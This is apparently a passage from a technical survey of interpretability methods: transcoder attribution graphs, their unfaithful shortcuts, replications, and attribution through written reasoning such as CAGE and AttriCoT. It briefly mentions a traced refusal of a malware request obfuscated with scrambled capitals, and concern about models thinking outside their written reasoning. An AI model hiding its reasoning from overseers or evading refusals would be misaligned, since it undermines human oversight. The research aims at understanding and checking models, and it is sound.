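The graph's readable parts, called features, are the units of a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to predict an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder has many more units than the MLP has neurons, but training pushes almost all of them to zero on any given token. Researchers hope that each unit will then respond to one recognisable concept, which single neurons often fail to do.

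In the simplest design, each layer has its own transcoder, and a feature in layer 5 helps to predict only the output of layer 5's MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder* instead. Its features read the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. If *x*ₖ is the residual stream at layer *k*, *a*ₖ the list of feature activations there and *ŷ*ₗ the predicted MLP output at layer *l*, then

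*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ *x*ₖ)

*ŷ*ₗ = Σₖ *D*(*k* → *l*) *a*ₖ, for *k* = 1 to *l*.

The matrices *E* and *D* are what the transcoder learns, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a sparsity penalty:

λ Σᵢ tanh(*c* · ‖*D*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ), summed over all features *i*.

Here λ and *c* are constants the researchers choose, and ‖*D*ᵢ‖ is the combined length of all the vectors that feature *i* writes, across all layers. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is roughly a count of the active features.

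The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and an error of 11.5%.

Ameisen and colleagues then replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions and ran the result on its own. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, errors in early layers feed into later ones, and a copy that gives a different answer this often can't explain the original's answers.

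A *local* replacement model, built for each prompt, adds back whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP's output in some direction is 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.3, an error node supplies the other 0.7. Each layer has one error node per token position. Like RelP, the local model treats attention patterns and the denominators used in normalisation as constants. Its output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly, but this is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

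### From features to a pruned graph

The graph has four types of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. With attention and normalisation frozen, and the features standing in for the MLPs, the direct path from one feature to another contains only additions and multiplications by constants. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ · *w*(*s* → *t*),

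where *w* adds up every direct route from the vectors that *s* writes to the vector that *t* reads, whether the route stays at one token or passes through attention heads. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. If a "Texas" feature gets 3.0 from "Dallas" features, 1.5 from "state" features and −0.5 from error nodes, its input is 4.0.

Attribution graphs improve on gradient methods mainly because their edges are exact for the local replacement model, whereas EAP scores are estimates. The remaining uncertainty is whether the replacement model resembles the original.

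A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it by influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the matrix of these rescaled edges, then *A*² covers all two-step paths, *A*³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

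where *I* is the identity matrix. A node's importance is its influence on the logits, weighted by their probabilities. The default setting keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of this influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one edge in 500.

The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers read the features' labels, group similar features by hand into "supernodes", and draw a diagram of the groups that seem most interesting. The published pathway is therefore a selection from the pruned graph, which describes the replacement model and not the original. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that detect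 a maths problem.

### What the two graph scores measure

Two scores describe how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes:

replacement = influence of tokens / (influence of tokens + influence of error nodes).

The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's immediate input that comes from tokens or features rather than error nodes. The average covers every node that receives edges and weights each one by its influence on the output.

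Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The token's influence on the logit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the error nodes' influence is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the replacement score is 0.4. The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the logit. The logit has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.8, and the feature has a weight of 0.8 and a share of 0.5, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. Completeness is higher because it counts the feature's input to the logit as fully explained, even though half of the feature's own input comes from an error node.

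This completeness score is largely unrelated to completeness in circuit evaluation. Its ideal value is 1 rather than 0, and calculating it involves no ablation. Both graph scores ignore signs, so inputs of +5 and −5 count as a large amount of explained input even though they cancel out.

When Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

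| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cross-layer transcoders do better than per-layer ones mainly on the replacement score. On an example prompt from a patent document, the cross-layer design had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the per-layer design, while their completeness scores were similar, at 0.80 and 0.78 respectively.

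### Testing the graph on the original model

Neither score measures how the original model responds to changes, so Ameisen and colleagues test graphs with interventions. They change a group of features, often by flipping the sign of their activations, put the altered contribution into the original model, and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

For the sum 36 + 59, the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit route and left the size routes mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. The graph was more useful for predicting which route would be disrupted than for predicting the model's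 new answer.

These tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers keep attention frozen during the intervention, so a direct edge from one feature to the next is almost certain to show the predicted effect. Only the indirect effects further along provide a real test. The researchers also typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They often have to push features well below zero before the output changes much. In the acronym example, flipping the sign of a feature for "say something with A in the middle" had only a minor effect, and a visible effect required five times that strength.

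Two broader checks don't rely on hand-picked examples. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on downstream features. The rank correlation between the graph's influence values and the measured effects was 0.72, which is good but leaves room for many individual errors. They also made the same disturbance in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The agreement fell substantially with each further layer, so a single step in a graph deserves more trust than a long chain of steps.

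Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but in the second check their responses to disturbances were slightly less like the original model's.

### Prompts on which the graph explains little

Frozen attention and error nodes are two reasons why Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The features for refusal were visible at the end of the prompt, but the graph didn't show what had activated them.

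Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the model's answer. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks about an unfamiliar name, and features for known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph would need to show what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but by default it shows only active features. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". Someone who doesn't already suspect a particular feature would have tens of millions to consider.

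A reader can at least partly detect these gaps by seeing error nodes or noticing that a graph doesn't answer the question. But if a transcoder reproduces the MLP's outputs perfectly by a different method, nothing in the graph shows the difference.

### When a perfect imitation computes something else

Olah (2025) constructs an example of this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The original model is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two units per number, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A transcoder trained on random lists learns almost exactly these units.

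Olah then repeated one list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

*p* · ReLU(λ *p*·*x* − *b*),

which recognises the whole list and produces the whole answer. With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, it outputs exactly *p* when it sees *p*. On the nearby list (1, 1, 0.8, 0, …) it would by itself output 0.8 in all three places, although the correct values are 1, 1 and 0.8. The three ordinary features that *p* should have activated had shifted so that they stayed off.

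The original layer has not memorised the repeated input *p*. The transcoder has, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, and the total reduction grows with how often *p* appears. In Olah's tests, whether such features formed depended on the product of repetition and sparsity pressure. Real training text contains many repeated passages, so an attribution graph could show a model using a memorised passage when it actually computes the result.

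Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the original layer's *Jacobian*, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At *p*, the true layer's first output depends only on its first input, but the memorised feature makes the transcoder's first output depend on all three. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the memorised feature, though some ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah calls this result preliminary and expects complications in real models. A transcoder might learn to manipulate its gradients, and a perfect match may not be desirable, because neurons that each serve several concepts blur the original's Jacobian.

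The note also gives a reason for optimism, which is that transcoders have to match the model's state layer by layer, and this limits how far their methods can diverge from the model's. Similarly, two different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list, but if they also had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because its features can predict a late layer's output without using anything the layers in between have computed.

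### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this with a tiny network whose correct circuit is known, because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), *g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1).

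If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1, and otherwise both are 0. *g* and *h* depend on *c* and *d* in the same way. The second layer has one neuron, *i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore computes the answer in two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

With enough sparsity pressure, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the features each recognise one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and write both the intermediate XOR results and the final answer. The other four detect that one of the pairs doesn't differ. A graph of this transcoder would show the inputs leading to the XOR results and, separately, straight to the answer. It would omit the link from the XOR results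 to the answer, although the real network fails without that link. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network found both steps.

The graph scores could not reveal the mistake, because the reconstruction is perfect: the error nodes are all zero, so the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1. The researchers recommend testing directly by cutting the connection between the two layers in the original model and checking whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the layers may just be reinforcing the same feature, which is the situation cross-layer transcoders are meant to simplify.

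The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because an already active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. Suppose that *c* times the activation is 1 and that each vector a feature writes has length 1. A feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76. If it writes to four layers, the combined length of its vectors is √4 = 2, so its penalty is tanh(2) = 0.96. Four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total penalty of 3.05. The true multi-step circuit therefore has a larger penalty than the false one-step circuit, even though both predict the MLP outputs equally well.

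The researchers' preferred remedy, which they had not yet tried, is to add up the lengths of a feature's vectors instead of combining them, so that writing to four layers counts as 4 rather than 2. A reader who had tried this while training transcoders for Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. One reason may be that if the sum stays inside the tanh, the penalty in the example rises only from 0.96 to 1.00. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but would still allow shortcuts across those layers.

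Other readers questioned how much the toy result matters. One argued that a false circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but replied that correct predictions aren't enough for faithfulness, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different. Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this function. The researchers answered that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps. Their answer seems right for anyone who wants to know whether a model reasons through an intermediate step or has memorised the answer, because the shortcut hides that distinction.

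### Signs of the same shortcut in real models

The evidence from language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all of the contribution to the top logit came from features in the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it built up steadily across layers with per-layer transcoders. The two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different teams, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

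Active features are also not always concentrated in early layers. One group reports that their number generally rose through the model and dropped sharply only in the last few layers. The group used a different rule for choosing active features, so the pattern may depend on the details of training. Its results appear in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

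The researchers' most concrete example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma can recite. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". With per-layer transcoders, the researchers found features for lists of present-tense verbs that help produce the word. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them in the negative direction changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph connected the individual words of the licence almost directly to the answer.

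One graph suggests that the model uses general grammar plus some memorisation, while the cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation. The interventions show that the verb features can influence the output, which favours the first account. But the researchers acknowledge that the model may use a shallow lookup here, in which case the cross-layer graph would be correct.

Collapsing a pathway makes it look cleaner and shorter than it is, so the error is harder to suspect than estimation error or irrelevant links, which add clutter. A collapsed pathway also scores well on the standard measures. Ameisen and colleagues treat short paths as an advantage because they are easier to understand, and report an average path length of 2.3 for a cross-layer graph of one prompt, compared with 3.7 for a per-layer graph. Some of that difference is real simplification. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the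 per-layer graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features that the cross-layer graph merged into the first layer. However, the per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, and these interactions are missing from the merged version. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

### What other groups could reproduce

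The Dallas result has held up in a different model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation of the method, to trace the question in Gemma 2 2B and again found "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features to ten times their activation on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This supports the idea that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, but such strong interventions can't show how much it normally relies on that step. The replication also isn't fully independent, because it came out of an Anthropic fellowship and two of the researchers also worked on the original method.

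Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines a behaviour that researchers had already studied by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder had about 590,000 features and a token accuracy of 59%.

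Goodfire found sensible features, including several that respond just before the larger number in a sequence. But the features did not divide up the task as the neurons do. The feature with the most influence on one of the likely answers favoured numbers above about 60 regardless of the year in the prompt, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 06 and 14. Goodfire had selected features from a single prompt, and other starting years may well have their own specialised features. In that case, the graph correctly describes one example but does not show a more general mechanism.

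The joint review reports a similar problem with addition. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry-like operations, whereas attribution graphs show features for particular combinations of digits. Training a transcoder preserves information but not its geometric arrangement, so the features can break a smooth structure into a table of separate cases. The review describes attribution graphs as execution traces, which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but don't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

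The replications on several small open models produced generally sensible graphs, though some parts were uninterpretable or missing. In many cases, there were too many error nodes for researchers to follow the important circuits. Cross-layer transcoders usually had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, but not dramatically higher. The review also found that matching the original model more closely doesn't always improve the graph. When researchers trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to match the original model's predictions, the divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

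In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey cites the growing need to investigate misbehaviour by AI systems and the concern that models will do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. These are reasons to prefer work with earlier practical benefits, so the shift is not in itself evidence for or against the accuracy of attribution graphs.

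## How is influence traced through the steps a model writes out?

An attribution graph over internal features explains the prediction of a single token. A model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens before its answer, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. Token-level methods trace influence across this text, from the prompt through the written steps to the answer. Their nodes are tokens or sentences, so they don't show what happens inside the model between one token and the next.

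The simplest approach attributes the answer directly to the prompt. Suppose a model answers the Dallas question by writing "Texas so Austin". To test whether "Dallas" mattered, we could remove it from the prompt and measure how much less likely "Austin" becomes. But "Texas" is still in the written steps and may be enough to produce "Austin", so "Dallas" gets almost no credit, even though it influenced the model earlier, when it wrote "Texas". Gradients have the same problem because they treat the written tokens as fixed.

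In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-3 8B on finding several facts scattered through a long text. The model's own reasoning received about 80% of the credit for the answer, rising to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. The share of key prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the prompt by credit fell from 26% to below 10%.

The sources that direct attribution misses can matter to someone checking an answer. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promised a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Direct attribution pointed to the message confirming the cancellation, which did not mention insurance. Tracing one step at a time led back through an earlier decision about eligibility to the customer's health problem and the ID used to look up the booking.

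### CAGE on three written tokens

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) introduced CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to recover this indirect influence. CAGE starts with a *base attribution*, any method that scores how much each earlier token influenced one generated token. It applies this method to every generated token and stores each token's scores as one row of a table. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum, so that each row adds up to 1.

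With invented scores for the Dallas example, and only two prompt words for simplicity, the table might look like this. Each cell shows the raw score and then the normalised one:

| Written token | Dallas | capital | Texas | so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1.8 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.1 | | |
| so | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.5 | |
| Austin | −0.3 → 0 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 1.2 → 0.6 | 0.2 → 0.1 |

The normalised scores are the edge weights of a graph. To find the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin", we multiply the weights along each route and add up the routes:

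- directly: 0
- through "Texas": 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54
- through "so": 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- through "so" and then "Texas": 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045

The total is 0.605. The same calculation gives "capital" 0.395, so the two prompt words share all the credit for the answer. Direct attribution would have credited only "capital".

Ameisen and colleagues use the same sum over routes to prune their graphs of internal features. CAGE applies this sum to the table of normalised scores, giving each written token a row of total influences. To explain an answer of several tokens, CAGE adds up those tokens' rows. In practice, Walker and Ewetz work with whole sentences to save computation.

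Following only the strongest route can miss a lot of influence. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar sum to models that reason about images. In one example, an important image patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct attribution, 51st by the strongest route and 2nd by the sum of all routes.

Normalising the rows makes the scores easy to read, but it attributes every written token entirely to the earlier text. In the example, "Dallas" and "capital" share all the credit for "Texas", although the model must have learned in training that Dallas is in Texas. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction of how influence spreads through the text, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

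### Deletion and insertion tests

Nobody knows the true influence of each sentence, so researchers test whether a method's ranking of sentences predicts what happens when they remove text. In a *deletion test*, they remove the highest-ranked sentence from the prompt, then the next highest as well, and so on, recording after each removal how likely the model is to produce its original output. If the ranking is good, this probability falls quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better.

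Suppose a prompt has three sentences, and the probability, scaled to start at 1, falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 as we remove them one at a time. The area under this curve is 0.38 if the whole test is one unit wide. A poor ranking that puts the most important sentence last might give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an area of 0.75.

An *insertion test* starts with everything removed and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better. RISE is the area for either test, while MAS also accounts for the sizes of the attribution scores. When Yuan and colleagues stopped tracing influence through intermediate tokens, their RISE score fell from 0.610 to 0.470 on the insertion test and rose from 0.187 to 0.273 on the deletion test.

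Walker and Ewetz used deletion tests, replacing sentences with end-of-text tokens. They compared CAGE with direct attribution for five base attributions:

- *Perturbation* replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens and measures the drop in the log-probability of the generated text.
- *Context length probing* makes the same replacement but measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next tokens.
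- *ReAGent* replaces text with plausible alternatives from another model.
- *Integrated gradients*, the technique behind EAP-IG, here blends the real input with end-of-text tokens.
- *Attention × IG* multiplies those gradient scores by attention weights.

The main tests used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B on 500 examples from each of two datasets. MorehopQA contains questions that require several facts and some reasoning, while in Facts the model has to repeat some of the statements in its prompt. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, which covered five base attributions, two models, two datasets and two metrics (RISE and MAS). The average improvement was 11% and the largest was 30%. CAGE also did better in all 40 comparisons with the smaller Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B. On a set of maths word problems, it did better in all 40 comparisons across the four models, by 16% on average and by 37% at most.

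The size of the gain depends heavily on the base attribution, as the RISE deletion scores for Qwen 3 8B show (lower is better):

| Base attribution | MorehopQA, direct | MorehopQA, CAGE | Facts, direct | Facts, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.207 | 0.159 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.160 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
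| Attention × IG | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.235 | 0.232 |

Some of the 40 wins are tiny, and the wins aren't independent, because the same examples produce many of them. On MorehopQA, choosing a better base attribution method helps more than adding CAGE to a poor one. Direct attribution with context length probing scores 0.249, far better than CAGE with integrated gradients. The test may also favour the perturbation methods, because two of them remove text the same way the test does.

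The 40% average gain that the paper highlights comes from another measure, used only on the maths problems. Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into each problem and measured the proportion of original sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. Its best average was 0.635, so more than a third of the original sentences still received too little or too much credit.

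### Do the scores predict real removals?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) objects to both the usual scores and tests. A gradient predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model responds almost linearly over the whole change, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

Removal tests measure a full-size change, but they give the model inputs that never appeared in its training, such as a run of end-of-text tokens in the middle of a question. If the answer then becomes less likely, the removed sentence may have been important, or the strange input may have disrupted the model.

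Madsen and colleagues therefore require a faithful attribution to meet two conditions. *Agreement* means that the scores predict the effects of interventions to within a set tolerance:

|observed change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

If the scores predict that removing "Dallas" will lower the logit for "Austin" by 2.0 and it falls by 1.7, the error is 0.3, so the scores pass the agreement test with a tolerance of ξ = 0.5 but fail with ξ = 0.2. *Validity* means that training prepared the model for the altered inputs. On this view, gradients fail on agreement and standard removal methods fail on validity.

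Their remedy is to train the model on masked contexts. They trained their own model, Steerling-8B, to restore tokens hidden behind a special mask token, hiding anywhere from none to all of the text. The model therefore learned to treat the mask as "no information at this position", and a token's score is the drop in the answer's logit when the mask replaces that token. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

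This does not help explain an existing model that never trained on masks, although Madsen and colleagues think fine-tuning can provide a weaker version. Validity also doesn't guarantee agreement when several tokens are removed at once, for example if a prompt mentions Dallas twice and each mention can compensate for the loss of the other.

Softer versions of the deletion test, which keep each word with a probability equal to its score instead of removing words in a fixed order, don't fully avoid the objection either. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps three times as many words as one whose scores average 0.2, and may look better for that reason alone. They correct this by raising each method's scores to whatever power gives all the methods the same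 average. After the correction, no method was consistently best at picking out words sufficient to preserve the output. Even with the correction, the tests replace the vectors of dropped words with zeros, which Madsen and colleagues count among the inputs that don't occur in training.

### Removing written steps one at a time

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, June 2026) studies the links between the steps in a single piece of written reasoning. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence or step at a time, leaves the rest of the text as the model wrote it, and measures how much less likely each later step becomes. The shortened text may be odd, but it contains no zeros or placeholder tokens. AttriCoT then fits a linear model in which each earlier step adds a fixed amount to the log-probability of a later one. The result covers every pair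 of steps, but the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

These are direct effects, like the raw scores in CAGE's table, and AttriCoT does not combine them to trace influence through intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues tested it with four open reasoning models on five datasets of maths, science, general knowledge and logic problems. For each step, they removed up to 20% of the earlier text, highest-ranked first, and measured how far the step's log-probability fell. On grade-school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of Thought Anchors, an earlier method that also removes one sentence at a time. Asking the model to rank the steps gave at best about half of AttriCoT's score.

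The test gives AttriCoT a slight advantage over Thought Anchors because it measures the same quantity AttriCoT uses to rank the steps. Thought Anchors ranks them by the change in the whole distribution over next tokens.

Across models and datasets, the first steps depended heavily on the prompt. This dependence then weakened and usually rose again between halfway and four fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were checking their answers against the question, but haven't yet tested this. They also calculate an entropy for each step, which is low if the step depends on a few earlier ones and high if it depends on many.

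Removing one step at a time can't reveal that either of two steps can make up for the loss of the other. Adding runs that removed two steps at once improved the scores on grade-school maths by less than 1%. But a linear model has no term for an effect that appears only when both steps are missing, so the small improvement doesn't show that such pairs are rare.

### How an error travels along a chain

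In the Dallas example, suppose the base attribution wrongly splits the credit for "Texas" equally, giving "Dallas" 0.5 instead of 0.9. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" then falls from 0.605 to 0.345, and "capital" ranks first. The error shrinks from 0.4 to 0.26 because 65% of the influence on "Austin" passes through "Texas" (0.6 directly and 0.05 through "so"). An error about a step does more harm the more the answer depends on that step, and it affects every explanation that passes through it.

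Attribution errors compound across steps. If 90% of the credit at each link goes to the right source and the rest is lost to irrelevant text, about 48% reaches the right source after seven links. In the customer-service conversations that Tang and colleagues studied, the longest route from a statement to its source averaged 6.9 links.

CAGE's normalisation prevents errors from growing indefinitely. When Walker and Ewetz removed it, the values in one example exploded, and allowing negative scores also made signs flip along the chain. But setting negative scores to zero prevents random errors from cancelling out. If 100 irrelevant tokens each have a random score of +0.01 or −0.01, the errors add up to about zero before this step and about 0.5 after it. Normalisation then reduces the real sources' share of the total to make room for these errors. Long texts allow more such errors. *How Does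 Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which builds its graphs from attention weights, warns that very long contexts may make these graphs noisier too.

Stopping the trace early also leaves some credit unassigned. Pan and colleagues trace back only one extra step through the reasoning. If the first pass assigns 10% of the credit to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second traces 60% of that 90% to the prompt, the prompt receives 10% + 54% = 64% and the remaining 36% is never assigned. On MorehopQA, this shortcut took 0.72 seconds, compared with 11.2 for a full token-by-token trace, but its RISE deletion score was about 10% worse (0.128 instead of 0.116).

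Tang and colleagues' method, Tokengeist, repeatedly traces a message to the three most relevant earlier ones, and its accuracy depends heavily on the base attribution method. Using the attention weights of Llama 3.1 8B on the customer-service conversations, it found 89% of the original sources, compared with 19% for direct attribution. A trace can also reach the right source through incorrect links between messages. With AttnTrace, a weaker base method, Tokengeist still found 77% of the sources but scored only 20 out of 100 for identifying the correct links, compared with 53 for plain attention.

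These figures measure agreement with reference graphs that other language models produced. GPT-4.1 also wrote the assistant's side of the conversations, but the attention weights came from Llama. The results therefore show that Tokengeist can find where information in a text came from, but not how GPT-4.1 used it.

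## Why can a traced pathway look noisy or spread out?

A traced pathway with hundreds of parts may mean that the model's computation really is spread across many parts, or tracing may have made a computation with only a few important parts look spread out. Gradient estimates can be wrong, the chosen nodes can split one contribution into many small ones, and adding up scores over a whole prompt can hide what happens at a single word. Models also contain real links that do nothing useful, and even a perfectly accurate method would include them.

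To check whether the tracing method makes a pathway look noisy or spread out, researchers can change the method and keep the model the same. If the new pathway is smaller and still passes the same tests, the extra parts came from the method.

### Saturated attention

A gradient is close to zero wherever the output has stopped responding to the input, as in the ReLU example earlier. In real models this often happens in attention, because the softmax output barely changes once a head attends strongly to one position. If only that position's score varies, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), where *s* is the score measured relative to the other positions.

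Suppose a head's score for the city is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope of attention weight against score is only 0.0025 at 6, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, more than 40 times too small. The slope is so small because the head puts nearly all its attention on the city in the clean prompt.

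Kramár and colleagues found this problem in the open model Pythia-12B in 2024. Many of the important nodes that attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose attention weights differed greatly between the two prompts. Their method, AtP*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and it removed many of the misses.

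EAP-IG reduces the problem by averaging gradients along a straight path between the prompts, but gradients can be close to zero on parts of that path too. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found this in the first and last fifths of the path for one edge in the name-completion task. Its method, also called EAP-GP, replaces the straight path with one that follows the model's own gradients, choosing each step to bring the output closer to the output on the corrupted prompt. In tests on six tasks and three sizes of GPT-2, the method improved faithfulness by up to 17.7%.

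With enough steps, the average gradient can be right even when parts of the path are flat, as in the ReLU example, where half of the path was flat. But flat stretches waste steps. With five evenly spaced gradients, three would fall inside or on the edge of the flat fifths, leaving two to measure almost all of the change. Taking more steps along the straight path might therefore achieve some of the same improvement.

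### Opposite effects that nearly cancel

A node can influence the answer both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose a node adds 5.0 to the logit gap directly and removes 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −4.95, the node's score falls to 0.05. If it underestimates it by 10%, the score rises to 0.95. A modest error in one component can therefore make the node look unimportant or nearly double its score.

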